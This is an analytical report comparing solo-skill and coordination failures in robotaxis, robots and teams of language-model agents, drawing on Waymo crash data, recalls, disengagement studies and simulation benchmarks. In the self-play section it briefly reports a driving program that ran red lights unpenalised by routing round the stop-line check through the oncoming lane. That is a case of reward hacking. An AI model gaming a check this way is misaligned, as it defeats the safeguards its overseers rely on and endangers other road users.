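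Waymo made its cars more assertive during 2025, and this does not seem to have led to more injuries. Its newer figures imply about 90 injury crashes in the 144 million miles after the first 127 million, where the benchmark predicts about 520. This reduction is as large as before, so the cars may previously have waited longer than they needed to. But the mix of roads also changed, since Waymo began offering public freeway rides in November 2025.

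Waymo designed this comparison, chose the benchmark and wrote the crash reports, though it publishes the data so that others can check the result. The benchmark includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers, which is appropriate for judging whether robotaxis make today's streets safer but sets a low standard for judging how well a car drives. Waymo would also like to compare its cars with sober, attentive drivers, but nobody knows how many miles such drivers cover. The benchmark also doesn't adjust for time of day.

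Waymo also leaves out crashes in which nothing touched its car, because police records don't count an untouched vehicle as part of a crash. This keeps the two sets of data comparable, but it can exclude failures of coordination. For example, if a robotaxi stops without warning and the two cars behind it swerve into each other, the comparison would not include that crash.

### What outsiders found

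The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers, published its own comparison in July 2026. Its researchers read the crash reports and judged which crashes a reasonable person would have reported to the police, because Waymo has to report scrapes that most drivers would ignore. In 45% of the crashes on Waymo's data site, neither vehicle's speed changed by even one mile an hour.

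According to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, Waymo's cars had 64 police-reportable crashes in about 50 million driverless miles, a rate 68% lower than human drivers had in the same places and years. Their injury crash rate was 81% lower, almost exactly Waymo's own figure. The institute still relied on Waymo for the cars' mileage and the text of the crash reports.

Robotaxis had a rate of police-reportable crashes 76% lower than human drivers in Phoenix and 71% lower in Los Angeles, but only 35% lower in San Francisco, the most crowded of these cities. In Austin their rate was 4% higher, on a small sample. Waymo's injury figures have the opposite pattern, with a reduction of 89% in San Francisco and 71% in Phoenix, so the San Francisco crash rate is not clear evidence that the cars lose their advantage where they meet more road users.

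The two measures count different crashes, so human drivers will look safer than they are in a city where police seldom record minor ones. Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026) reports the institute's complaint that patchy American data make accurate comparisons difficult.

An earlier study seems to contradict the intersection result. In a matched comparison published in *Nature Communications* in 2024, Mohamed Abdel-Aty and Shengxuan Ding found that automated vehicles were less likely than human drivers to crash in most situations, but had about twice the odds of a crash while turning and about five times the odds at dawn or dusk. They compared about 2,100 crashes of vehicles with automated driving or driver assistance to more than 35,000 crashes of human-driven vehicles.

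A study that samples only crashes has no data on miles driven, so its odds describe the mix of crashes more than how often they happen. Suppose 20 of every 100 human crashes happen during turns, or odds of 1 to 4. If the odds for automated vehicles are double that, or 1 to 2, then about 33 of every 100 automated crashes happen during turns. At the overall rates in the IIHS study, which Smart Cities Dive gives as 4.06 crashes per million miles for human drivers and 1.28 for Waymo, human drivers would have 0.81 turning crashes per million miles and robotaxis 0.43. Robotaxis would still crash less often while turning, but their advantage would be smaller than for other crashes.

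This fits the recordings from Argo AI's cars, in which turns across oncoming traffic produced the largest delay. But the 2024 study combines different kinds of vehicles and predates most of Waymo's driverless miles, so it is weak evidence about today's robotaxis.

### Safe cars that settle nothing

Waymo credits the intersection result largely to how its cars respond to drivers who run red lights. Avoiding such a driver takes quick detection and braking, but no negotiation. Only the robotaxi adjusts, so the two do not interact in Markkula and colleagues' sense. A car could do this very well and still be unable to work out with another driver who goes first on a narrow street.

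A car that stops whenever it is unsure will also have few crashes, but its crash rate won't show the delays because it is measured per mile. If dealing with other road users had added ten seconds to each of Waymo's 271 million miles, the delays would total about 750,000 hours and the crash rate would be the same.

Trouble sharing the road is most likely to show up in rear-end crashes, since a driver can run into a car that stops for no visible reason. These crashes made up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes over its first 127 million miles. In the IIHS study, Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did, but were rear-ended only 40% less often.

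The crash reports don't show how many of these crashes involved a surprising stop, but some clearly did not. The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash* reproduces a September 2026 report in which a Waymo was waiting at a red light in Atlanta before 4 a.m. when a car moved into its lane and hit it from behind. Better coordination by the robotaxi would not have prevented that crash.

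### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025 a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and switched off traffic lights along major roads. At those intersections, drivers had to work out among themselves who went first.

Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* describes how its cars handled a power outage. The cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes send a request for a person at the company to confirm that going ahead is safe. On the day of the outage, they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals and sent far more of these requests than usual. A backlog built up, and some cars waited so long that they added to the congestion. Waymo then paused the service, had the cars pull over, and brought them back to its depots in waves.

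The cars shared the confirmation staff, so each request delayed the others. Suppose the staff can answer 20 requests a minute and normally receive 10. If an outage raises this to 30, the queue grows by 10 a minute, and after an hour a new request waits half an hour behind 600 others. Each request may be sensible, but the cars are all reacting to the same outage, so they send their requests at about the same time.

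In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the law professor Bryant Walker Smith noticed that some stopped robotaxis were blocking others. Clearing such a jam means releasing certain cars before the rest, as in a sliding puzzle. He suggested that this may be hard for a company that treats each car as independent instead of as part of a larger system. Before Waymo published its explanation, he had also listed other possible causes, including badly managed queues of help requests, lost wireless communication, and cars that refused whatever the staff proposed.

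Waymo's figure of 7,000 crossings doesn't measure how much its cars disrupted traffic, and the company gave no count of the requests, the waits or the blocked cars. If one crossing in 200 had ended in a long wait, about 35 cars would have stopped at intersections, each holding up the traffic behind it. Waymo said it would give the cars information about regional outages so that they could cross dark signals more decisively.

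The episode was mainly a coordination failure, although human staff were part of it. The cars could evidently recognise a dark signal and identify the rule that applied. They got stuck because they needed confirmation before applying the rule among other drivers, and their requests for it interfered with one another.

### Three companies in one standoff

By late October 2026, pedestrians had filmed a standoff between a Waymo, a Zoox (Amazon's robotaxi) and a Tesla Cybercab. Herger (2026), in *First Robotaxi Triell*, calls it the first three-way standoff on film, after earlier ones between two robotaxis. He writes that developers trained these vehicles to handle erratic human drivers, and that other robotaxis are erratic in a different way.

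The standoff resembles the tunnel game, in which programs that worked perfectly with copies of themselves got stuck when paired with programs from a different run. But the only evidence is a video, without the cars' internal records. The Waymo may have been waiting for the Zoox, or one of the three cars may have stopped for a reason unrelated to the others. Standoffs like this will become more common as more companies' cars use the same streets, unless the companies agree on a rule. Human drivers probably prevent many of them now by going first.

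### Closed lanes and police orders

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo from the state's freeways from 11 November 2026. According to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’: California DMV Restricts Waymo Freeway Operations* (2026), the department cited three cars that had entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. Another car appeared to try to pass a *traffic break*, in which police cars weave slowly across all lanes to hold traffic back. Waymo stopped driving on freeways in the rest of the country a week later. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that the company must show its cars can handle construction zones and emergency scenes before they return.

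On 20 November Waymo announced two recalls it had filed with NHTSA the day before, one concerning closed freeway lanes and the other concerning intersections where an officer directs traffic by hand. Both recalls are changes to software in cars that Waymo itself owns. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports that each appears to cover the whole fleet of 4,488 cars.

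The closed-lane problem had occurred before. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the filing for an earlier recall, lists six events in Phoenix in April and seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area on 18 May. Waymo updated the software in June and resumed freeway driving on 25 June. Rivers counts eight more closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three on 9 November, none with a collision or injury.

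One way to sort these failures is by whether the car would still have gone wrong with nobody else there. A car that drives past a ramp closure sign would do the same with no workers behind the cones, so it failed to read the road. A car that tries to overtake a police traffic break would have no trouble on the same road without the police.

| Event | What the cars did | Main cause |
|---|---|---|
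| Phoenix, April 2026 | Drove past ramp closure signs into planned work zones | Reading the road |
| Bay Area, 18 May 2026 | Drove between cones into closed lanes | Reading the road, or putting another hazard first |
| US 101, November 2026 | Entered an active construction closure | Reading the road |
| Freeway traffic break, November 2026 | Tried to pass the police cars holding traffic back | Coordination |
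| Officers directing traffic, recall of November 2026 | Stopped for a hand signal, then did not stay stopped | Both |
| San Francisco blackout, December 2025 | Waited at dark signals and blocked one another | Coordination |

The May events don't clearly belong to either category. In the filing, Waymo described the defect as failing to recognise the construction zone, wrongly giving priority to avoiding other, unspecified freeway hazards, or both. If one of those hazards was a car cutting in, the robotaxi may have been reacting to another driver when it went between the cones. The June update addressed both possibilities by improving recognition of work zones and giving higher priority to avoiding them.

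The work zone failures also came in clusters. Five of the Phoenix events happened on one day, as did all seven Bay Area entries in May, and three cars entered the same closure in November. Cars with the same software tend to misread the same scene in the same way. Better coordination within the fleet, such as a warning from the first car, might have stopped the others, although poor coordination did not cause the initial failures.

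The traffic break is the clearest coordination failure. Hogan says his first one confused him, but he slowed down and stayed behind because police cars were swerving in front of him with their lights on. According to Rivers, the Waymo briefly drove onto the shoulder to get past, until the police blocked it. The officers were communicating by the way they moved, like the drivers in Braunschweig, but the Waymo treated their cars as slow traffic. It had presumably detected them, since it steered round them.

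Both kinds of failure contributed to the recall over hand signals. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that the recall followed a collision, which happened after a Waymo had obeyed an officer's directions and then something briefly hid the officer from view. Losing sight of the officer is a perception problem, but a human driver would keep waiting, because an order to stop still holds when the officer is out of view. The fault resembles the one in the Munich simulator, where the car lost track of the oncoming driver and drove on. Waymo finished updating the software on 6 November, two weeks before it announced the recall.

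Robotaxis have also made mistakes around school buses. Drivers in the US must stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and wait until the lights go off. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* covers Waymo cars that stopped for a bus but set off again too early, without any collision. Claims Journal reports that NHTSA reopened the matter in November 2026 after numerous further incidents, most of which happened after Waymo said it had installed a fix. The bus's lights work like a traffic signal, so this error is closer to breaking a fixed rule than to failing at negotiation, but the driver and the children crossing the road still rely on the car to stay where it is.

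The June filing and Rivers' count together include 24 cases of robotaxis entering closed freeway lanes and one known attempt to pass a traffic break. This supports the view that, on freeways, unusual road layouts cause the cars more trouble than other road users do. The count doesn't apply to city streets, where the cars meet other people far more often and where most failures to settle who goes first would not lead to a recall.

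### What the reports leave out

The federal order that requires companies to report crashes doesn't cover standoffs. Companies file no crash report when two robotaxis block a street for ten minutes without touching each other, or when a pedestrian gives up and walks around a stopped car. Recalls deal with safety defects, so they also don't cover cars that are merely slow or confusing. The blackout became a public issue because it affected a large part of a city at once.

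The available reports contain little about causes. A crash report like the one from Atlanta gives the vehicles' positions and movements in the last moments, with the location blacked out. It doesn't record what the software expected the other driver to do, which an investigator would need to know to tell a prediction error from bad luck. In the June recall filing, the "Description of the cause" field is blank, so the reader has to infer the cause from the description of the defect.

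The records also lack a count of encounters. Miles are a reasonable measure of exposure to crashes in general, but a coordination failure can happen only when a car meets another road user. Ten standoffs in a million miles would be a good result for a fleet that had 100,000 meetings on narrow streets, but a poor one for a fleet that had 100. NHTSA and the National Transportation Safety Board are investigating a Waymo that struck a child near a school in Santa Monica in January 2026. Their findings could show how the car's software predicted the child would move, which routine reports leave out.

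Jonathan Adkins, head of the Governors Highway Safety Association, argues in Smart Cities Dive that people should judge robotaxis by consistent data over millions of miles, not by a viral video. He is right about injury crashes, and those data favour the robotaxis. Federal crash data include nothing comparable for standoffs and blocked intersections, so a bystander's video is often the only public evidence.

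## Counts of failure causes, and settings where coordination was made easy

For years, California required companies testing self-driving cars to report every *disengagement*, meaning every time the software or the safety driver ended automated driving, and to describe the cause. These descriptions come closer to explaining why a car went wrong than crash reports, which seldom do. Researchers have since sorted thousands of them. If most involved other road users, that would support the strong claim that coordination is the main bottleneck for autonomy.

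### Why automated driving ended

Zhang, Yang and Zhou (2021), in *Disengagement Cause-and-Effect Relationships Extraction Using an NLP Pipeline*, analysed 14,282 disengagement reports from 2014 to 2020. Test drivers, not the software, initiated more than 80% of the disengagements. The researchers attributed more than 75% to errors in perception, localization and mapping (knowing where the car is), planning or control. They put other drivers and vehicles in a separate category, which seems to cover at most a quarter of the cases. That category would miss some failures involving other road users, because a car that wrongly expects an oncoming driver to yield has made a planning error and would count towards the 75%.

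Studies also define "planning" differently. *A Survey on Automated Driving System Testing* (2022) reports 41% for planning discrepancies, but that category includes mistakes about the car's own position, which Zhang and colleagues counted separately.

The best support for the strong claim comes from the 6,584 reports for 2023. Ward (2024), in *Areas of Improvement for Autonomous Vehicles*, traced 1,926 of them (29%) to incorrect predictions that led to a poor motion plan. In driving software, prediction usually means forecasting what other road users will do. However, each company reuses its own stock phrases, so the reports contain only 312 different descriptions. A single phrase from a company that filed many reports could account for most of the 1,926.

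*Automated Vehicle Crash Sequences* (2021) covers a smaller group of disengagements, the 41 that occurred in crashes, and its results are nearly the opposite of Zhang and colleagues'. It attributes 16 of the 41 (39%) to a reckless road user and none to a fault in the car's perception, hardware or software. Part of the difference is that crashes usually involve somebody else. The researchers also had to create their own categories, because California didn't require companies to use uniform terms.

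Even careful coders would disagree about the cause of many failures. Suppose a car's sensors detect an oncoming van late, the software predicts that the van will slow down, the car starts to turn left, and the safety driver brakes. A coder could blame perception, prediction, planning or a cautious driver, and each answer would be partly right. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) gives a similar example, in which bad sensor data causes what looks like a planning failure, and only the company's own logs could reveal the real cause.

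The number of disengagements is as unreliable as the labels. Drivers take over less often as they come to trust a car, and a company can change how readily its software hands control back to the driver. A company can also route its cars around unprotected left turns, which avoids any disengagements those turns would have caused. The reports state where each disengagement happened but not how many miles the cars drove on each type of road, so nobody can use them to calculate whether city streets are harder than freeways.

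This gap has already led to a doubtful conclusion. Ward describes an analysis of reports up to November 2018, which found that the software was less likely to disengage on streets than on freeways, and takes this to suggest that busy streets pose fewer unforeseen challenges. But Zhang and colleagues summarise an analysis of the same period as finding that human operators were more likely to step in on streets. The software may have coped better there, but safety drivers may also have stepped in before it detected any trouble, as they would if it was bad at predicting what people would do.

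California changed its autonomous vehicle rules on 28 April 2026 (California State Assembly, *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations*, 2026). California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* mentions complaints that disengagement reporting could produce too many reports of routine events unrelated to safety. The new requirements focus on system failures, immobilised vehicles and hard braking (California DMV, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*). Counting immobilised vehicles might capture some of the standoffs that federal crash reports miss.

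### What goes wrong in teams of language models

In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) identified 14 ways teams of language-model agents fail. With help from six human experts, they studied seven popular systems on more than 200 tasks. They grouped the failures into three categories: *system design*, which includes disobeying the task description or repeating steps; *inter-agent misalignment*, which includes ignoring a partner's input; and *task verification*, which covers poor checking of the result.

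| Category | Largest count (1,642 runs) | Range across the paper's three counts |
|---|---|---|
| System design | 44.2% | 37–44% |
| Inter-agent misalignment | 32.3% | 31–37% |
| Task verification | 23.5% | 21–31% |

About a third of the failures came from agents working badly together, and system design was the largest category in every count. These categories at least allow a comparison between coordination failures and other causes, whereas Khatua and colleagues sorted their 50 failed runs only into kinds of coordination failure.

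The share of failures due to each cause would probably change for agents that belong to different people. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) points out that Cemri and colleagues studied teams that shared a workspace and were directed by a single program. When each agent keeps its own private record, there is no shared conversation to lose or reset, so those failures disappear. Others take their place, such as an agent having a useful ability that its partners never discover.

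Weak models add failures that fit none of the categories well. *MASLab* (2025) tested a multi-agent system called AgentVerse on a small model, Qwen-2.5-14B-Instruct. More than half of the errors on two of the three test sets were answers in the wrong format, as were 22% on the third. In one step, the model has to list a fixed number of helpers in a set format. A coder could attribute a badly formed list to the design, to communication or to the model.

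The benchmark that gave the same tasks to one agent and to two allows a rough check on the causes of failure without anyone having to classify them. GPT-5 failed 52% of the tasks alone and 72% in pairs. If a pair also fails every task that a solo agent fails, working as a pair accounts for 20 of those 72 points, or 28% of the failures. GPT-5.5 failed 44% alone and 49% in pairs that shared their code, so working as a pair accounts for only about a tenth of those failures. The assumption is crude, since a pair will sometimes solve a task that a solo agent fails. Still, the comparison suggests that most failures by these newer pairs come from being unable to write the software.

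### Robots with nobody in the way

A robot putting dishes away in an empty kitchen has no one to coordinate with, so its failures reflect the limits of its own skill. Five of the control programs in *ManipScope* (2026) each had 100 attempts at a series of tasks. They grasped a mallet 79% to 95% of the time, but four of them put a box of tea in a skillet at most twice, and the fifth did so 26 times.

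Results on physical robots vary as widely:

- In *X-World* (2026), the best program completed 98 of 120 attempts at six tabletop tasks (82%), and its three rivals completed 45% to 58%.
- In *RxBrain* (2026), a program set the table in 97% of attempts and put away glasses in 95%, but picked up trash in only 68%.
- In *Foresight* (2026), success ranged from 8% on a task with Lego that needed precision to 65% on arranging objects.

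Small failure rates add up over a day's work. The program in *RxBrain* had an average success rate of 87% across its three tasks. At that rate, a robot doing five chores would finish all of them only about half the time. The navigation policy in *TASC* had a similar success rate in simulated crowds. The tests are too different to rank the two precisely, but a household robot with these skills would often need help even when working alone.

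### Warehouses, aircraft and traffic lights

Besides counting failures, one can assess a weakness by looking at settings where someone removed it. Amazon had deployed hundreds of thousands of robots in its warehouses by 2025, according to *DeepFleet* (2025). Waymo's whole fleet a year later was 4,488 cars. Amazon's robots meet constantly as they carry shelves and packages across the same floors, but they don't negotiate. Software assigns each one a task and a path that avoids the others.

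*Lifelong Multi-Agent Path Finding in Large-Scale Warehouses* (Li, Tinka and colleagues, 2020) showed how such a planner can keep up with new orders. The planner resolves only the collisions due within a limited time and ignores later ones, which new orders would probably change anyway. In simulation, a single controller using this method handled up to 1,000 robots, enough to fill 39% of the free squares on the map.

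Engineers still work on these planners, mainly to move more goods. *Late Autumn* (2026), for instance, tests whether a language-model agent can improve throughput by rewriting a general planner to suit one warehouse. The robots lose time waiting for one another, but they don't need people to decide who goes first.

The success of warehouse robots is not clean evidence for the strong claim, because warehouses also make other things easy. The floor is flat and mapped, there is no weather, and companies keep most people away from the robots. A robotaxi with a perfect central planner would still have to recognise a closed lane.

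Aircraft are more like two cars on a street, because they have different owners and meet at speed. Airliners carry a collision-avoidance system called TCAS. When two airliners are on course to come too close, their units contact each other, and one tells its crew to climb while the other tells its crew to descend. If both units choose the same direction at once, the unit on the aircraft with the higher identification number reverses its choice. Two identical cars at a gap have no such tie-breaker unless their makers agree on one.

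The system failed on 1 July 2002 over Überlingen in southern Germany, where a Russian passenger jet and a cargo plane were converging. An air traffic controller told the Russian crew to descend. Seconds later, the Russian crew received a TCAS instruction to climb, and the cargo crew received one to descend. The Russian crew followed the controller, the cargo crew followed TCAS, and both planes descended until they collided, killing all 71 people on board. If the Russian crew had climbed, the planes would have moved apart. The disaster happened because there were two sources of instructions and no rule, clear to everyone, about which took priority. International rules now require pilots to follow TCAS.

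Traffic lights do the same job for drivers with less effort, and the San Francisco blackout showed how much robotaxis depend on them. But a light only coordinates drivers who respond to it in the same way, and a program trained in simulation may learn to respond differently.

### Billions of kilometres among copies

The largest attempt to train that skill directly is Apple's GIGAFLOW. In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) trained a driving program on 1.6 billion kilometres of simulated driving, using self-play and no recordings of human drivers. A run took less than ten days on one eight-GPU computer and, at the quoted price of under $5 per million kilometres, would have cost less than $8,000.

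One neural network controls every road user, up to 150 in each simulated town. Each gets its own destination and its own mix of rewards for reaching it, avoiding collisions and obeying signals, so some drive cautiously, others run red lights, and a few drive against the traffic. None of them can see another's destination or rewards, so the network has to cope with many kinds of partner even though all of them are copies of it.

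The system learned basic driving before it learned to coordinate. One test closed all but one lane of a highway, so several lanes of cars had to merge. After a billion steps of experience, the cars could drive forward without crashing, but only those on the right got past the closure. After a hundred billion steps, all of them got through reliably. Merging three streams of traffic without lights took a trillion steps. Basic driving therefore took about a hundredth of the experience needed to merge at the closure, which supports the claim that coordinating is harder than driving alone.

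The finished program beat the best earlier results on three driving benchmarks. In one of them, Waymax, it had 187 collisions in 44,097 runs. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues examined each collision and judged only five to be avoidable and the program's fault. They blamed the benchmark's simulated drivers for 104, and the other 78 occurred in runs that began with road users already touching. However, the simulated drivers follow a simple formula, so the test involves little real negotiation.

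GIGAFLOW's cars drove more than 3 million kilometres between incidents when all of them were set to put safety first. Human drivers in the United States average about 829,000 kilometres per police-reported crash. But GIGAFLOW's cars drove in a simulation where all the drivers were copies of one another.

*TerraZero* (Wu, Rangesh and colleagues, 2026) later reported a score of 94.19 out of 100 on nuPlan, another of the three benchmarks, compared with 93.8 for GIGAFLOW. Its program also led on InterPlan, a harder test that includes construction zones, jaywalkers and overtaking with oncoming traffic, with 70.87 against 63.66 for the next best. On a larger version of InterPlan, the program scored 95.5 for avoiding collisions that were its fault but only 67.1 for progress along its route. Like the most cautious robot in the cafeteria, it avoided collisions partly by making little progress.

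Self-play may also matter less than its scale suggests. In *DriveZero* (2026), a program that trained among up to ten copies of itself had no consistent advantage over one that trained among recorded and formula-driven traffic. Either self-play adds little once a program can drive, or the benchmarks don't measure what it adds.

### Whether the skill carries over to people

Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, tried to reproduce GIGAFLOW on a map of Tartu, Estonia, where they hope to run a real car. Their networks were a tenth the size of GIGAFLOW's and scored far lower on benchmarks. Their staged tests are more useful than the scores. In 63 of them, one car approached on a main road and another on a side road with a give-way line, timed to collide if neither slowed.

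No cars collided, but the car on the main road gave way in 59% of the tests, and hiding the line changed the outcome in only one case. The copies had learned to settle who goes first without learning the rule people use. A driver from Tartu on the main road would expect to go first, but the program on the side road might go too.

On another benchmark, the program sometimes pulled out to pass a vehicle while a car was coming the other way. Both cars braked and neither moved again, the same deadlock as in the narrow-street example. The program also sometimes ran red lights without being penalised. The simulator penalised cars for crossing the stop line on red, but the line covered only the lane entering the junction, so the program drove round it through the oncoming lane.

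Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, measured how much worse a driving program does when the other road users change. They tested their program among copies of itself and then in *log replay*, in which the other road users repeat recorded human movements whatever the tested car does. They also trained versions that were penalized for straying from a small model of human driving, built from ten minutes to 30 hours of recordings. Here are some of the results, as the share of runs with a collision.

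| Training | Among copies | Among recorded people | Among recorded people, tested car at fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play only | 1.0% | 2.7% | 2.1% |
| Self-play and 30 minutes of human driving | 0.2% | 2.0% | 0.7% |
| Self-play and 3 hours of human driving | 0.2% | 1.6% | 0.6% |
| Imitation of 52 days of human driving | 6.1% | 4.4% | 1.6% |

A program trained purely by self-play had nearly three times as many collisions with recorded human drivers as with copies of itself. Some of the increase is unavoidable, because a recorded driver can't brake for the car in front. At-fault collisions largely exclude such cases, and adding half an hour of human driving data to the training cut them by two-thirds. Half an hour is hardly enough to teach a program to drive, and self-play had already done that, so the program more likely learned from the data which of several workable ways of driving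 people use.

Recorded people can't negotiate, though, and these tests haven't shown that any of the programs can settle with a live driver who gets a contested gap. *SPACeR* (2025) names divergence from human behaviour as one of the main obstacles to using self-play on real roads. Nearly all the programs also receive the exact positions of nearby vehicles, which a real car has to work out for itself. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) begins to address this by training programs from simulated camera images.

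### Which explanation fits each field

Whether self-driving cars fail more often at driving alone or at coordinating with others depends on which failures one counts. Most of the freeway incidents behind Waymo's 2026 recalls came from misreading closed roads, a failure of solo skill. The lack of a shared rule better explains standoffs and mistakes about who goes first, since programs that settle such encounters among themselves still do worse with people until they learn human habits. The disengagement reports cover both kinds of failure, but their labels are too loose to show which is more common.

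Robots that handle objects often fail even in rooms where nobody is in the way, so they are limited mostly by solo skill. Difficulty with coordination better explains the failures of robots that cross crowds, although poor sensing causes some of them too. Most of the failures in *TASC* were collisions with pedestrians, and warehouse robots manage far busier floors when a planner removes the need to guess what other robots will do.

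Shared code and a lead agent closed the gap between pairs of coding agents and the solo agent, so the pairs had mainly lacked a shared way to organize their work. Most of the remaining failures come from limited skill at the tasks themselves, since GPT-5.5 fails more than 40% of the same tasks when working alone.

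## What this means for safety testing

Solo tests can find many important faults. A car that can't recognise a closed lane, for example, will fail on a test track with cones and no traffic. But a solo test can't show whether an oncoming driver understands the car's signal, whether two self-driving cars will each wait for the other, or how long the people behind them will be stuck. To find out, a tester has to add other agents, and the result then depends on how those agents behave.

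### Traffic that repeats a recording

The easiest way to include other road users in a test is to replay a recording of them. The nuPlan benchmark puts a car's planner in the place of a recorded driver for 15 seconds and lets it steer. In log-replay mode, everyone else moves exactly as they did in the recording.

Those movements are real, but they come from a scene in which the car drove differently. Suppose the recorded car was travelling at 10 metres a second with another car 20 metres behind it. Because of uncertainty about a pedestrian, the tested planner brakes gently, at 2 metres per second squared. The car behind keeps its recorded speed and hits it about 4.5 seconds later. A real driver would have slowed down, so this crash is a fault of the test. nuPlan's scoring accounts for some of these cases by reducing a run's score to zero only for collisions that were the planner's fault.

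In log replay, the other cars repeat their recorded movements whatever the planner does. A planner that pushes into a gap will get through if the recorded driver happened to leave room, and crash if he didn't. Either way, the developer doesn't find out whether the driver would have responded by braking, holding his speed or accelerating to close the gap. Planners trained on recordings don't learn this either. According to *CaRL* (2025), planners that learn by imitating recorded drivers score 85 to 90 out of 100 in log replay but have trouble once the other cars respond to them.

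### Traffic that responds

In reactive simulation, programs control the other road users and respond to the tested car. The standard version in nuPlan, described in *Towards learning-based planning* (2024), uses the Intelligent Driver Model, a formula that sets a car's acceleration from its own speed and its distance to the vehicle ahead. Only vehicles respond. The developers kept pedestrians and cyclists on their recorded paths because their behaviour is "often uncooperative and thus hard to model". A test like this therefore can't show whether a pedestrian would step aside for the car.

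The formula also doesn't account for vehicles in the next lane, so simulated cars ignore one that is trying to move over, then brake too hard once it is in front of them. They also leave large gaps and yield early, which makes planners look better than they are. *When Planners Meet Reality* (Hagedorn, Donkov and colleagues, 2025) replaced the formula with SMART, a neural network trained on recorded traffic. Over eight seconds, the movements of SMART's vehicles differed from those of real ones by an average of 0.75 metres, compared with 9.6 metres for the formula. The table gives some of the planners' scores out of 100, which combine safety, progress and comfort. The log-replay scores come from earlier papers.

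| What steers the tested car | Log replay | Formula traffic | SMART traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| The human driver's recorded movements | 94 | 80 | 76 |
| PDM-Closed, a planner based on rules | 93 | 93 | 89 |
| PlanTF, trained by imitation | 85 | 77 | 72 |
| Diffusion Planner, trained by imitation | 90 | 83 | 78 |
| CaRL, trained by trial and error in simulation | 94 | 93 | 90 |

The top row replays a real recorded drive, with no planner involved. That drive loses 18 points because the traffic around it no longer matches the recording. A low score in reactive simulation can therefore come from the simulated drivers as well as from the planner.

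A second study, *nuPlan-R* (Peng, Yao and colleagues, 2025), suggests how much depends on the choice of simulated drivers. It also replaced the formula with a network trained on real traffic, but used a different network. Both studies used the same 14 kinds of hard scene, and their scores with formula traffic agree to within about a point, so the results are comparable.

| What steers the tested car | Formula traffic (both studies) | SMART traffic | nuPlan-R traffic |
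|---|---|---|---|
| The human driver's recorded movements | 69 | 64 | 86 |
| PDM-Closed | 75–76 | 74 | 67 |
| PlanTF | 59–60 | 58 | 73 |
| Diffusion Planner | 68–69 | 63 | 76 |

The rule-based planner beats Diffusion Planner by 11 points with SMART traffic but loses to it by 9 with nuPlan-R traffic, so a company could justify choosing either planner by picking the simulator. One likely reason for the difference is that nuPlan-R's network controls only the vehicles that matter most to the tested car, while the rest follow the recording. This keeps the scene closer to what really happened, which should favour the recorded human drive and planners trained to imitate such drives.

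So a planner's score means little unless the developer also reports which traffic the planner was tested in. *Driving is a Game* (2025) sets a good example by testing with all three kinds: log replay, the formula and SMART. *ReactSim-Bench* tests the simulated drivers themselves. In its 2,636 scenes, it makes the automated car depart from the recording and measures whether the drivers around it can respond without hitting anything or leaving the road.

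Even realistic simulated drivers can be too predictable. To make runs repeatable, Hagedorn and colleagues had SMART always choose the most probable next movement. If a real driver yields six times in ten in some situation, a driver simulated this way yields every time, so the planner is never tested there against a driver who doesn't yield. Hagedorn and colleagues recommend less predictable traffic as a next step.

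Training with one kind of driver also transfers poorly to another. CaRL was trained with simulated drivers that follow a formula. When it had to change lanes in dense traffic, it scored 66 with those drivers and 29 with SMART drivers. The exact scores are unreliable because only ten scenes were that dense, but most other planners also scored lower with SMART.

### Traffic that looks for trouble

Dangerous encounters are rare, so a simulator that copies ordinary traffic spends nearly all its time on uneventful driving. Shuo Feng and colleagues addressed this in a 2023 *Nature* paper on a method they called dense reinforcement learning. They trained simulated drivers to make hostile moves against the tested car at moments when a crash was possible, and dropped the uneventful moments from the training data. They reported that this sped up safety evaluation by a factor of 1,000 to 100,000.

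The speed-up depends on correcting for how often the hostile moves happen. Suppose a driver cuts in sharply in one encounter in 100,000, and the tested car crashes in a tenth of those cases. Its true crash rate is one in a million encounters, so a tester would need 100 million ordinary encounters to see about 100 crashes. If the simulator makes the cut-in happen in one encounter in ten, 10,000 encounters produce about 1,000 cut-ins and 100 crashes. The tester then divides the simulated crash rate of one in 100 by 10,000, because the simulator made cut-ins that much more common, and gets the true rate of one in a million.

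The calculation is only as accurate as the figure of one in 100,000, which has to come from recordings of real traffic. If people cut in more often in front of robotaxis that always give way, the correction will understate those cars' crash rate.

Later projects have made hard scenes easier to produce. *AGENTS-LLM* (2025) uses language models to edit recorded scenes, for instance by adding a pedestrian who crosses in front of the car. The edited scenes need checking. In one staged accident, the model put the crashed vehicles at the right distance but overlapped them far too much.

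Hostile simulated traffic is unsuited to finding deadlocks, because a simulated driver can cause one just by staying still, which reveals nothing about the tested car. The deadlocks that matter happen between two programs that are both designed to cooperate, and testers can find them by running those programs together.

### Five stages of testing

The evidence from driving, robots and coding agents suggests testing a system in stages, each with less predictable partners than the last.

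| Stage | Who else is there | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Solo baseline | Nobody | Errors in perception and basic skill |
| With a copy | The same program, running separately | Deadlocks between identical decisions |
| With strangers | Programs from other developers, and older versions | Conventions that don't match |
| With people | Drivers, pedestrians or colleagues | Misread signals, and people who test the machine |
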